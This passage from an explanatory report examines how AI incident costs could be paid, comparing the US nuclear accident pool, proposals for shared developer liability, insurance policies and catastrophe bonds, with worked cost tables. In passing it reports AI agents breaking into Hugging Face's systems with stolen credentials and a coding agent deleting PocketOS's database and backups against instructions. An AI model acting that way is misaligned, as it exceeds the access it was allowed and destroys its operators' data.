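An exemption would also shift costs within a group. If the industry's revenue is $100 billion and each rival subtracts $10 billion before the calculation, B's bill falls from $28 million to $21 million and D's rises from $56 million to about $63 million. C still pays $42 million. An exemption would matter more among deployers, because there may be many thousands of them. Charging 50,000 deployers would bring in an average of $2,500 each, and much of that could be spent on collection. It would be cheaper to charge only the few hundred that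 spend the most on AI.

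## The US nuclear accident pool and its proposed AI versions

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, sets in advance the most that owners of American nuclear reactors could owe for another company's accident, whereas American banks learned what they owed for the rescues of 2023 only afterward. The Act collects most of the money only if an accident happens. Several writers have drawn on it, or on similar schemes, to design rules for AI.

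### Three layers of money

In the 1950s power companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would provide only $60 million of cover. Congress limited the industry's liability to $560 million and promised that the government would pay the other $500 million. In 1975 it began to replace that promise with a charge of up to $5 million per reactor, which owners would pay after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report written for the commission by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). The charge could then raise $400 million and insurance provided the other $160 million, so large reactors no longer needed the government's money.

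Today each plant must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers offer. The premium for a plant with one reactor averaged about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors split the excess, paying an equal share for each reactor they own. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current limits.

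| Source of money | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Plant's liability insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500m |
| After-the-event charge | All 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158m each | $15.0bn |
| 5% surcharge, if the charge is not enough | The same reactors, up to $7.9m each | $0.75bn |
| Total | | about $16.3bn |

Beyond that, Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act doesn't say where the money would come from. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counted 94 licensed reactors in August. The pool includes these and one closed reactor in California.

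Suppose an accident causes $3 billion of damage. Insurance pays $500 million, and reactor owners split the other $2.5 billion equally, at about $26 million for each reactor, including the one that had the accident. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so this charge would run into a second year, and the maximum charge of $158 million would run into a seventh. The yearly limit protects owners but could delay payments to victims. Most of the bill for an AI emergency arrives within days or weeks, so a similar AI pool would need to borrow against its members' future payments.

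In 2024 Congress extended the authority to bring new reactors into the scheme by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Reactors already in it stay covered for as long as they operate. Reactor owners also have a reason to support renewal that oil companies lack, because they pay the nuclear charge only after a large accident, while oil companies pay their levy every year. The nuclear scheme also limits owners' liability, which the industry considers essential for building new reactors.

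### Channelling claims to the operator

The Act uses channelling, which means directing claims to one party regardless of who was at fault. Someone harmed by a nuclear accident can claim from the reactor's operator without first finding out whether the operator, the designer or a maintenance firm made the mistake. The operator's insurance and the industry pool also cover any other firm that is legally responsible. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove it was careless.

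Channelling would help when a developer and a deployer each blame the other and neither pays, a problem The Future Society's experts described. But it can also make the protected firms less careful. Making a nuclear operator pay makes sense because it controls its own plant, whereas an AI developer may have no say over whether a deployer lets an agent move money between bank accounts. If all claims went to the developer, the law could let it recover some of the cost from a deployer that had ignored its safety instructions.

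### Three Mile Island and the cost outside the pool

Price-Anderson money can pay for part of the response as well as for harm. Arceneaux and colleagues list incident response and precautionary evacuation among the covered costs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists reasonable living expenses for people who leave their homes. Because the evacuation can be precautionary, the money can be available even if little radiation escapes. A similar rule for AI could repay an agency for investigating a breach that turned out to be harmless, as Australia's apparently did.

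The pool does not pay to clean up the operator's own plant. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 showed how much this leaves out. Insurers quickly advanced money to families who had left the area, some of whom later sent back what they hadn't spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses. All of it came from the plant's liability insurance, and no accident since has been large enough to trigger the charge on other reactors.

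Cleaning up the damaged reactor took about 12 years and cost roughly $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for claims and expenses. The owner could not pay for this alone, so Pennsylvania's governor brokered a separate plan in which the owner, its insurers, two states, the federal government and other electricity companies contributed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, to pay for stabilising and decontaminating a reactor after an accident.

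This insurance is easy to overlook when adapting the pool to AI. An AI pool without it would help people outside the developer but leave a nearly bankrupt developer without money to contain its own model.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and tells them about good practice elsewhere. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a power company that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout cites earlier studies by Rees and Gudgel that found INPO very effective.

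INPO also has financial leverage. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which plant operators own jointly, requires its members to belong to INPO and is currently the only provider of the compulsory insurance for cleaning up a plant. An operator that refused to join INPO could therefore lose insurance it needs to keep its reactor running.

It is less clear that the industry pool led operators to inspect one another. They had shared the cost of large accidents since 1975 but did not found INPO until 1979, when each reactor could owe at most $5 million. They founded it after one company's accident that year turned the public against the whole industry and made stricter regulation likely. Trout attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that firms with a shared reputation can police one another,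 but it does little to show that sharing accident costs is enough to make them do so.

### The liability limit as a subsidy

Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents or pay for them in full. Supporters reply that the system guarantees victims a source of money, that victims might wait longer for payment through ordinary lawsuits, and that the system has so far cost taxpayers very little. These claims are compatible, since a subsidy can cost nothing for decades and then a great deal in one year.

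The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan shows how far damages could exceed the liability limit. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that damages to the public exceeded $90 billion. It calculates that a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one site, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, about half that amount. Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage from Fukushima at more than $200 billion.

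The value of the subsidy depends on how likely such accidents are. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the industry would pay about $16 billion of it. Not having to pay the other $84 billion is worth $840,000 a year to the owner, about three quarters of a typical liability insurance premium. If the chance is 1 in a million, the subsidy is worth only $84,000 a year. Engineers can estimate these chances from decades of operating records and detailed models of each plant. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI, so the subsidy from a similar liability limit for AI developers could be trivial or enormous.

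In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) consider nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries they study. They point out that capping liability doesn't limit the harm, and they want to combine liability with much better records of how developers manage risk.

### Friedman's pool of rival developers

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that frontier developers, which train the most advanced models, should jointly cover catastrophic losses that one of them cannot pay. He bases the proposal on state insurance guaranty associations. When an American insurance company fails, an association in each state collects money from the surviving insurers and pays the failed company's policyholders, usually up to a limit.

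Under Friedman's plan, the developer responsible for an incident would normally have to run out of money before its rivals paid anything. This limits moral hazard, because a careless firm would lose everything it had before others helped. He accepts that bankruptcy might sometimes do more harm than good, for example if it scattered the firm's safety researchers or let a less careful competitor buy its technology. In such cases, rivals could start paying earlier, perhaps by lending the firm money.

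Rival developers would pay according to their estimated risk instead of equally. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, the size of a developer's models and its revenue from AI. He wants safer firms to pay less, but these figures mostly measure a firm's size. Doubling its spending on safety tests would not change what a developer owes, but selling fewer products would reduce it. The formula would have to include something like inspection results to reward care, and that could lead to disputes like the one over Europe's bank contributions.

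Friedman's plan covers damages but makes no separate provision for containment. If a court ordered a developer to repay a third party's clean-up costs, rivals would presumably have to cover whatever the developer couldn't pay. The developer's own containment costs would not qualify, nor would the cost of withdrawing a model before it had harmed anyone. Friedman also concedes that his plan has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable. This is a serious weakness for response costs, because victims such as Hugging Face would struggle to recover them in court. Even a successful claim could take years, so the pool would not provide money during an emergency.

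### Trout's limited and exclusive liability

Trout's 2024 proposal borrows more directly from nuclear law. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, the type of failure, or whether they involved weapons or critical infrastructure. The developer's liability would have three features:

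- It would be strict, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. The developer could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it.
- It would be exclusive, so only the developer would be liable and not, for example, its deployers or suppliers.
- It would have an upper limit, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

Because a firm can't pay more than it owns, victims could recover more with an insured liability limit above the firm's assets than with unlimited liability and no insurance. Trout suggests that raising the limit far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful and would mainly lead them to do less. Trout may be right about spending on precautions, but the public may need firms to do less of a very dangerous activity.

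The proposal covers harm to third parties but doesn't specify whether that harm includes their response costs. Its definition includes near misses, in which the main cost is often investigation and containment, so it would make sense for lawmakers to include those costs explicitly. The developer's own response would need separate insurance, as a nuclear plant operator's does.

Trout later changed his mind about the main problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a sudden bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, would be very unlikely to bankrupt the biggest technology companies, though it might bankrupt many start-ups. He now puts more weight on the race for customers, overconfident founders and the temptation to rely on other firms' good reputations. He favours a specialised insurer for a handful of developers, ideally one they own together.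 Trout's employer underwrites AI risks, so it has a commercial interest in compulsory cover, though it did not fund the research.

The nuclear model may also be hard to apply because AI incidents lack a clear boundary. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which events would count as an insurable AI incident and how much cover each level of severity would require. Radiation is usually measurable and comes from a known site. But if criminals use an AI model to plan a cyberattack that they could perhaps have carried out without it, even the best evidence may not show whether the attack was an AI catastrophe.

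### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a second model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. Like the institute's product liability bill, it would hold developers responsible, in this case by treating the development of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts already put some activities, such as blasting with explosives, in this category because reasonable care cannot make them safe. Anyone who carries out such an activity is strictly liable for the harm it causes.

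The bill would apply when an AI model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), strict liability suits such cases because victims can't see the design and safety choices made inside a few companies. The objection is that a developer would owe the same after an incident whether it had been careful or reckless. It would still have a reason to be careful, because it would pay less overall if its models caused fewer incidents.

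If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could demand the whole amount from any one of them, as the government can under Superfund. Those developers would then divide it according to how much of the harm each had caused, and developers with no part in the model would owe nothing. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, even if another company had modified the model.

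Deployers would not be liable under the bill, though victims could still sue them under other laws. The bill would also override contract terms that limit a developer's liability for catastrophic harm. In the worked incident, such a term cut the deployers' claim from $120 million to $12 million, so the override could help them if the incident were severe enough.

The bill contains no liability limit, insurance requirement or shared fund, and it doesn't mention containment or recall. Victims might recover response costs as part of their damages, but only if the harm reached one of the thresholds. If a response kept property damage to $300 million, with no deaths and no disruption of infrastructure, the people who paid for it would have no claim under the bill. The Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't have met a threshold either. But a solvent developer would have a strong reason to pay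 for containment, since stopping an incident early could spare it from strict liability.

| Scheme | Who pays first | Who covers a shortfall | Are containment costs covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | The plant's insurers | All large reactors equally, then perhaps Congress | Some costs outside the plant; separate insurance for the plant itself |
| Friedman | The responsible developer | Other frontier developers, by estimated risk | Only if they count as damages |
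| Trout | The developer and its insurers | Perhaps the government | Not stated for third parties; not for the developer |
| Future of Life Institute | Any frontier developer that contributed to the model | The other contributors | Only if they count as damages from a catastrophe |

### Would rival developers watch one another?

Only Friedman's plan, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, would charge uninvolved rivals. His main argument is that firms that share losses will watch one another. He argues that they would also share tools for making models safe and agree on common precautions, because each would gain from its rivals' safety. The firms know more about the technology than regulators do and can act faster.

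Whether developers would gain from inspecting a rival depends on the size of the losses. Suppose that developer A in the worked incident has a 2 percent chance each year of leaving its rivals with a $250 million shortfall, and that inspecting A costs $2 million a year and halves that chance. Inspection would then save B, C and D $2.5 million a year together, or about $830,000 each if they share the shortfall equally. No rival would pay the $2 million alone. All three would gain from splitting the cost, but each would prefer the other two to pay for it. If the shortfall were $10 billion, inspection would save each rival about $33 million a year, and any of them would gain from paying for it alone.

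Friedman's argument is therefore more convincing for catastrophes than for response costs of a few hundred million dollars. For smaller incidents, a joint inspector with compulsory fees, which is roughly what the nuclear industry built, would work better than hoping rivals will investigate one another.

AI developers also have less reason to cooperate than nuclear operators did in 1979. Unlike AI developers, most American power companies then had a monopoly in their own region, so they could not win customers when another company's reactor failed. If the AI industry's revenue is $100 billion a year, A's 10 percent share is $10 billion. If A collapsed and its customers moved to the others in proportion to revenue, B would gain about $2.2 billion in annual sales. At a 5 percent profit margin, B would make about $110 million more a year, which exceeds its $83 million share of the shortfall.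 B would still want to prevent an incident that could damage its own business, but it might be slow to warn A about a fault that seemed likely to hurt only A.

Because there are few frontier developers, each would pay a larger share of any loss and so have more reason to watch the others, and there would be fewer firms to inspect. But the pool would be fragile. Removing one reactor from the nuclear pool reduces the possible charge by about 1 percent, whereas removing D would take away a third of the firms available to cover A's shortfall. Developers also use similar training methods and software, so one flaw could affect several of them at once. If A and C each left a $250 million shortfall, B and D would owe $250 million each, three times as much as if A had failed alone. The government's original promise to nuclear operators may be a better guide than today's pool, because it supported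 the industry until there were enough reactors to share the cost.

A careful firm can reasonably object to paying for a reckless one. Friedman argues that this unfairness is useful because a firm that fears its rivals' recklessness has more reason to restrain them. But the firm needs some power to do so. INPO could take its warnings to the regulator, and an operator that left INPO could lose its insurance. If a careful firm has to pay for a reckless firm's mistakes but can't inspect it or stop a dangerous test, the charge is just a tax on the careful firm. An AI pool would therefore need the right to inspect its members and a way to penalize those that ignored its warnings, such as charging them more.

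Inspection could also reveal trade secrets. To judge whether A tests its agents safely, an inspector may need to see unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses that B, C and D would like to know about. Independent inspectors would protect these secrets better than staff borrowed from rivals. They could give detailed findings only to the developer they inspected, and tell the regulator and the pool about any serious fault it refused to fix. Rivals would then learn less from one another's mistakes, but a developer would be more likely to let the inspectors in. Friedman also suggests exempting safety agreements between developers from competition law.

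### An equal charge in the worked incident

After A pays its $150 million, the shortfall is $250 million. If B, C and D split it equally, as the nuclear pool splits costs among reactors, each pays about $83 million. The last column applies the nuclear rule as if A were rich. A would pay for its own $100 million response, and all four developers would split the other $300 million equally.

| Who bears the cost | Rivals pay by revenue | Rivals pay equally | All four pay equally, A is rich |
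|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $150m | $150m | $175m |
| Developer B | $56m | $83m | $75m |
| Developer C | $83m | $83m | $75m |
| Developer D | $111m | $83m | $75m |
| Deployers, third parties and public agencies | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total (before rounding) | $400m | $400m | $400m |

The equal charge is harder on B than on D. If the industry's revenue is $100 billion, B pays 0.42 percent of its annual revenue and D pays 0.21 percent. The charge would be much harder on a start-up with revenue of $500 million. If it joined the pool, it and the three other surviving firms would each owe $62.5 million, an eighth of the start-up's revenue.

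The nuclear pool charges the same amount for each reactor, so a company with 20 reactors could owe up to $3.2 billion before the surcharge, while a company with one could owe up to $158 million. Charging every AI developer the same amount therefore copies the nuclear rule too literally. A closer equivalent would count something that grows with a developer's activity, such as its large data centres, though firms would then argue about what counted as one. Nuclear law has settled a similar question by treating a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors as a single reactor, so the plant could owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge, instead of $995.6 million.

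The last column shows a more serious problem. Under the nuclear rule, a rich developer that caused the incident would pay only $175 million of the $400 million cost. Its rivals would pay the other $225 million, even though the developer could easily have paid it. An AI pool should therefore follow Friedman and charge rivals only for what the responsible developer can't pay.

If the pool covered only the same kinds of cost as the nuclear pool, it would probably exclude the deployers' $120 million, as Australia's livestock agreement would. Replacing a lost service is more like buying electricity from another plant than repairing radiation damage. A would pay $50 million of the remaining $180 million, and each rival would owe about $43 million.

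The equal charge still gives A no financial reason to act quickly, but Friedman's loan could. If the rivals lent A the $250 million and A stayed in business, A would have to repay them from future profits. Any further damage would add to the debt, so A would have a reason to contain the model early. But this works only if A's business is worth more than the debt. Otherwise A's owners would do better to let it fail, and the rivals would lose their money.

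## Insurance and catastrophe bonds

American reactor owners contribute to the cost of another company's accident only after private insurers have paid the first $500 million. AI developers can buy far less cover. Munich Re, for example, insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the newspaper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cost of a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

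Insurers could cover response costs more easily than those liabilities because response costs are usually smaller. But companies' existing policies pay only after particular events, which rarely include withdrawing a model as a precaution.

### What existing policies pay for

| Policy | Response costs it could cover | Usual trigger | Would a precautionary withdrawal qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Investigation, data restoration, lost income | Unauthorised access, malicious code, sometimes a system failure | Usually not |
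| Product recall | Notices, transport, disposal, replacement | A defect likely to injure people or damage property | Yes for physical goods, doubtful for a model |
| General liability | Other people's claims for injury or damage | Injury or property damage | No, and standard policies exclude recall costs |
| Professional liability | Customers' claims for financial loss | A claim that the firm did something wrong | No |
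| Business interruption | A deployer's lost income and extra expenses | Property damage or a cyber incident, sometimes at a supplier | Usually not |

Cyber insurance is the most useful of these for a victim such as Hugging Face. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, says typical policies cover unauthorised access whether a person or a machine is responsible. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* treats coverage as less certain, because insurers did not write these policies with autonomous agents in mind. Stewarts' view seems more convincing here, since the agents used stolen credentials to enter another company's computers. Hugging Face does not appear to have said whether it had a policy or made a claim.

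OpenAI would have had a weaker claim for its victims' costs. Stewarts explains that a cyber policy does not automatically cover attacks that the policyholder's own agents launch on others. Professional liability insurance might cover them, but generally only if the victim alleges that the developer did something wrong.

Recall insurance comes closest to paying for precautions, because a food company can claim before anyone falls ill. But insurers designed it for physical goods that someone has to collect and destroy. Some cyber policies cover a voluntary shutdown, but generally only to limit an actual or reasonably suspected attack. In the earlier example of the faulty model, nobody had broken in and nobody was hurt, so none of these policies would clearly pay any of the $60 million cost of withdrawing it.

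Deployers have a similar problem. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption when an AI system, such as a logistics platform, fails. But a working model that its developer switches off has not failed in the usual sense. Cyber policies also often exclude losses from government orders, and such an exclusion would probably have defeated a claim by Legion over Fable 5.

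Marine insurance has a more suitable rule, the "sue and labour" clause, which reimburses a shipowner for reasonable spending to prevent a loss that the policy would have covered. An AI insurance policy could similarly reimburse the cost of withdrawing a model, perhaps once an independent engineer had confirmed the fault.

### AI exclusions and new AI policies

The insurance broker Aon says more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers have begun to add explicit exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, one excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, another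 excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third applies to insurance for products and completed work. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion, which applies to any use of AI "by any person or entity".

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. But AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, as aicentral reports in *The coverage gap*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if they imposed AI exclusions. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* still predicts that the exclusions will spread to professional and directors' liability insurance, and the Insurance Services Office is considering another exclusion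 for AI agents.

Despite the many filings, these exclusions have a limited effect on response costs, because general liability insurance would have paid for little of the response anyway. Excluding faults in the underlying model would matter more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers refuse to cover these faults for now, because three developers supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses use, and one fault could lead to thousands of claims. Aon's Kevin Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but not many claims at once, according to aicentral. The exclusion makes sense for insurers, but it would leave deployers to pay the costs when a model is withdrawn.

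Some new policies cover AI explicitly. Cowbell will offer one from January 2027 to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* lists incident response, the correction of faulty outputs and runaway usage charges among the costs the policy could cover, but doesn't state a coverage limit. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC has followed another insurer, Beazley, by adding AI cover to its intellectual property policy. CFC's cover is unlikely to help with containment.

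Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose. A deployer that switched to an unfamiliar substitute in an emergency might therefore lose its cover. Other policies exclude systems whose behaviour the policyholder can't explain, which could rule out most advanced models.

### How insurance affects the speed of a recall

Insurance can speed up a response by providing money and expert help. Cyber insurers routinely keep specialists on call, and policyholders can reach them through a 24-hour hotline. A small deployer would struggle to find the same people during a crisis. There is little direct evidence of how much time this arrangement saves.

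Insurance can also slow the response to an incident. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cases in which cyber insurers supplied lawyers who stopped forensic firms from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. If that happened after an AI incident, other deployers might not learn that their systems had the same fault.

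Many policies also require the insurer's consent before the policyholder hires its own specialists or admits liability, and a recall notice can look like an admission. It is unclear how often these terms delay a response.

A third concern is that insurance makes firms slower to act. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, argues that a firm may "monitor and message" for too long after an incident because its insurer shares the cost of delay. The memo gives no data for this, but the logic is sound. Suppose the developer with the faulty model expects courts to make it pay half of the $150 million expected loss, or $75 million. Without insurance, it would withdraw the model, because withdrawal costs only $60 million. With a policy that covers 80 percent of its liability but none of its withdrawal costs, it would expect to pay only $15 million if it waited,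 so it would wait.

The insurer would then expect to pay $60 million. It would do better to contribute $50 million towards the withdrawal, leaving the developer to pay $10 million. Both would gain, but they might take weeks to agree. A policy that promised the contribution in advance would avoid the delay.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policyholder making a claim must also show what its AI system was allowed to do, what it did, and that the policy covers the resulting loss. The paper discusses reports that a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of the company PocketOS, despite instructions not to touch them. Those instructions would be weak evidence of a safeguard, because nothing technically prevented the deletion. Wiping an affected computer immediately may contain an incident but destroy the records needed for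 a claim, so the response team should copy them first if it can do so safely.

### How catastrophe bonds work

A catastrophe bond lets a company buy cover from investors instead of an insurer. The company, called the sponsor, sets up a separate legal entity that sells bonds and keeps investors' money in safe assets. The sponsor pays the investors regular interest. If a defined event (the trigger) occurs, the entity pays some or all of the money to the sponsor, and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends, typically after three to five years.

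Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money at the start, so it remains available even if the sponsor goes bankrupt. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s, mostly to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose catastrophe bonds for advanced AI in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Another design, the AI risk bond, targets unpredictable failures of current systems.

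| | Reti and Weil's bond | AI risk bond |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A frontier developer | A firm that builds or deploys an AI system |
| Trigger | A court award, a measurable event or total industry losses | A harmful event that the sponsor defines before the sale |
| Yield | The expected loss, plus a multiple of it and a surcharge for weak safety | Whatever investors demand after reading independent audits |
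| Use of the money | To cover the developer's liability | To compensate victims |

Neither design sets money aside for containment. Either could do so if the bond's terms said that response costs came first.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money each year. Because that estimate is very uncertain, they add another four to six times that amount, which gives a yield of 10 to 14 percent. On a $200 million bond, the average loss would be $4 million a year, and the sponsor would pay $20 million to $28 million a year. Over three years, the sponsor would pay $60 million to $84 million for cover that would probably never pay out.

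In the mathematical model that accompanies the AI risk bond, investors set the yield by comparing the bond with a safe investment. If the safe investment pays 4 percent and the bond has a 2 percent chance of losing everything, an investor who didn't mind risk would want a yield of about 6.1 percent (0.98 × 1.061 is about 1.04). Cautious investors want more, and if the chance of loss is high enough, no yield will attract them. In the model, a developer can normally lower the yield on its bond by making its system safer or disclosing more about it, because investors then see a disaster as less likely. Both effects depend on audits that investors can trust.

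Reti and Weil suggest that five large developers could each pay $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. If each developer sponsored its own bond, each bond would hold only about $70 million to $100 million. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. They acknowledge that an AI disaster would probably lower technology share prices at the same time, making the bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds.

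One argument is that if nobody bought the catastrophe bonds, this would suggest the risk is higher than developers assume. But investors might also refuse because they don't understand the product or think the developer is hiding something. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a similar point, and notes that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

### Choosing a trigger

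A trigger for response costs should be precise, quick to confirm and hard for the developer to manipulate.

| Trigger | Precise? | Fast? | Hard to manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court finds the developer liable | Yes | No | Partly, since the developer can settle first |
| An agent enters an outside system without permission | Fairly | Only if someone detects it | No, if the developer holds the records |
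| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Only if people agree which losses count | No | Mostly |
| A government orders a withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

A government-order trigger would have worked badly in 2026, although it looks best in the table. It would have released the money within hours of the order against Fable 5, even if there was no real danger. It would have released nothing after the Hugging Face break-in, because no government ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model. A trigger based on unauthorised access would have covered both the break-in and the Medicare incident, but nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the Medicare incident until the company reported it.

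The World Bank's pandemic bonds, issued in 2017, show how a precise trigger can fail. They paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, despite more than 2,000 deaths, because too few people had died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only in the spring of 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

A fixed threshold can also reward delay. Suppose a bond pays $200 million to A once damage passes $500 million. If damage has reached $480 million, A would lose the entire payout by stopping the model immediately. A better bond would pay 40 cents for each dollar of damage up to $500 million, so another $20 million of damage would bring A only $8 million.

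Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when a technical failure occurs and paying it out after a court confirms liability. Waiting for a court might suit compensation, but it is far too slow for emergency work. An independent reviewer with access to the developer's records could instead release a small part of the money within days, and the rest as responders document their costs. Someone other than the developer would also need the right to request a review, since the developer may prefer to hide the incident.

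### When insurers improve safety

An insurer that would have to pay for an incident has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect a developer, require certain safeguards and charge careful firms less. But insurance also creates moral hazard, so it improves safety only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the policyholder's loss of caution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds the most potential in catastrophes that harm outsiders, where firms often already take too little care. It finds less potential in small losses and faults that harm customers, because customers can already punish a careless firm by leaving.

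The historical evidence is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trout notes that American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers clearly liable and their insurers had sent in safety engineers. Technology also improved in those years, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline. He also reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

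*Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey of German businesses in which losses at firms with cyber insurance rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy. Insurers may have helped limit losses, but firms that buy cyber insurance may also be more careful than others.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, accepts that insurers may struggle to keep up with the technology. But he argues that they can use repeated tests of the models in place of missing accident records, and that even crude premiums would discourage some risky activity because firms would pay more as they did more of it. His argument is plausible for large differences between developers, such as whether they isolate their tests properly, but less so for small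 ones.

Insurers are less likely to improve safety when:

- criminals cause most of the harm by misusing the model
- hiring lawyers reduces claims more cheaply than making the model safer
- the developer insures itself through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft already do for some risks
- the policy limit is too low to justify an inspection

The last problem is serious at today's policy limits. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of an incident that uses up its whole policy, and a $2 million inspection would halve that chance. With a $50 million limit, the inspection saves the insurer an average of $500,000, less than it costs. With a $200 million limit, it saves an average of $2 million, equal to its cost. Higher limits therefore give insurers more reason to inspect, though they also increase moral hazard. The jointly owned insurer that Trout favours could provide a layer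 of cover beneath an industry pool like those used for nuclear risk.

### The worked incident with $200 million of cover

In the worked incident, A pays $150 million and leaves a shortfall of $250 million. If A had $200 million of cover that included other organisations' response costs, the shortfall would be $50 million. The table also shows two narrower policies with the same limit.

| Who bears the cost | No insurance | Covers A's own costs only | Covers everyone except deployers | Covers all response costs |
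|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $150m | $150m | $150m | $150m |
| Insurer or bond investors | $0 | $100m | $180m | $200m |
| Deployers | $100m | $60m | $70m | $20m |
| Third parties | $67m | $40m | $0 | $13m |
| Public agencies | $83m | $50m | $0 | $17m |
| Total | $400m | $400m | $400m | $400m |

A policy that excludes deployers pays out almost as much as the full policy, but leaves deployers with $70 million of costs instead of $20 million. If the rivals share any shortfall in proportion to revenue, the full policy cuts D's bill from $111 million to $22 million. A policy with a $50 million limit, like Munich Re's, would still leave a shortfall of $200 million.

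A has little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, because a $200 million bond would cost it $20 million to $28 million a year and would mostly protect other people. As with other judgment-proof firms, a law would probably have to require the cover.

It would also have to limit the insurer's right to refuse payment. Insurers often refuse to pay a policyholder that hid an incident or broke the policy's conditions. Here, refusal would barely hurt A, which would still lose $150 million, but deployers, third parties and public agencies would lose the $200 million. In many countries, compulsory car insurance requires the insurer to pay the victim first and then seek repayment from the driver.

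## Which funding rules survive competition

A law can force a developer to insure, but a voluntary fund set up by rival developers depends on its members staying in. Members can leave, pass the cost to customers, or take less care because others share the bill. Competitors abroad may never pay. A funding rule has to work despite these problems, and competition law limits what the rivals can agree on.

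### Why voluntary pools break up

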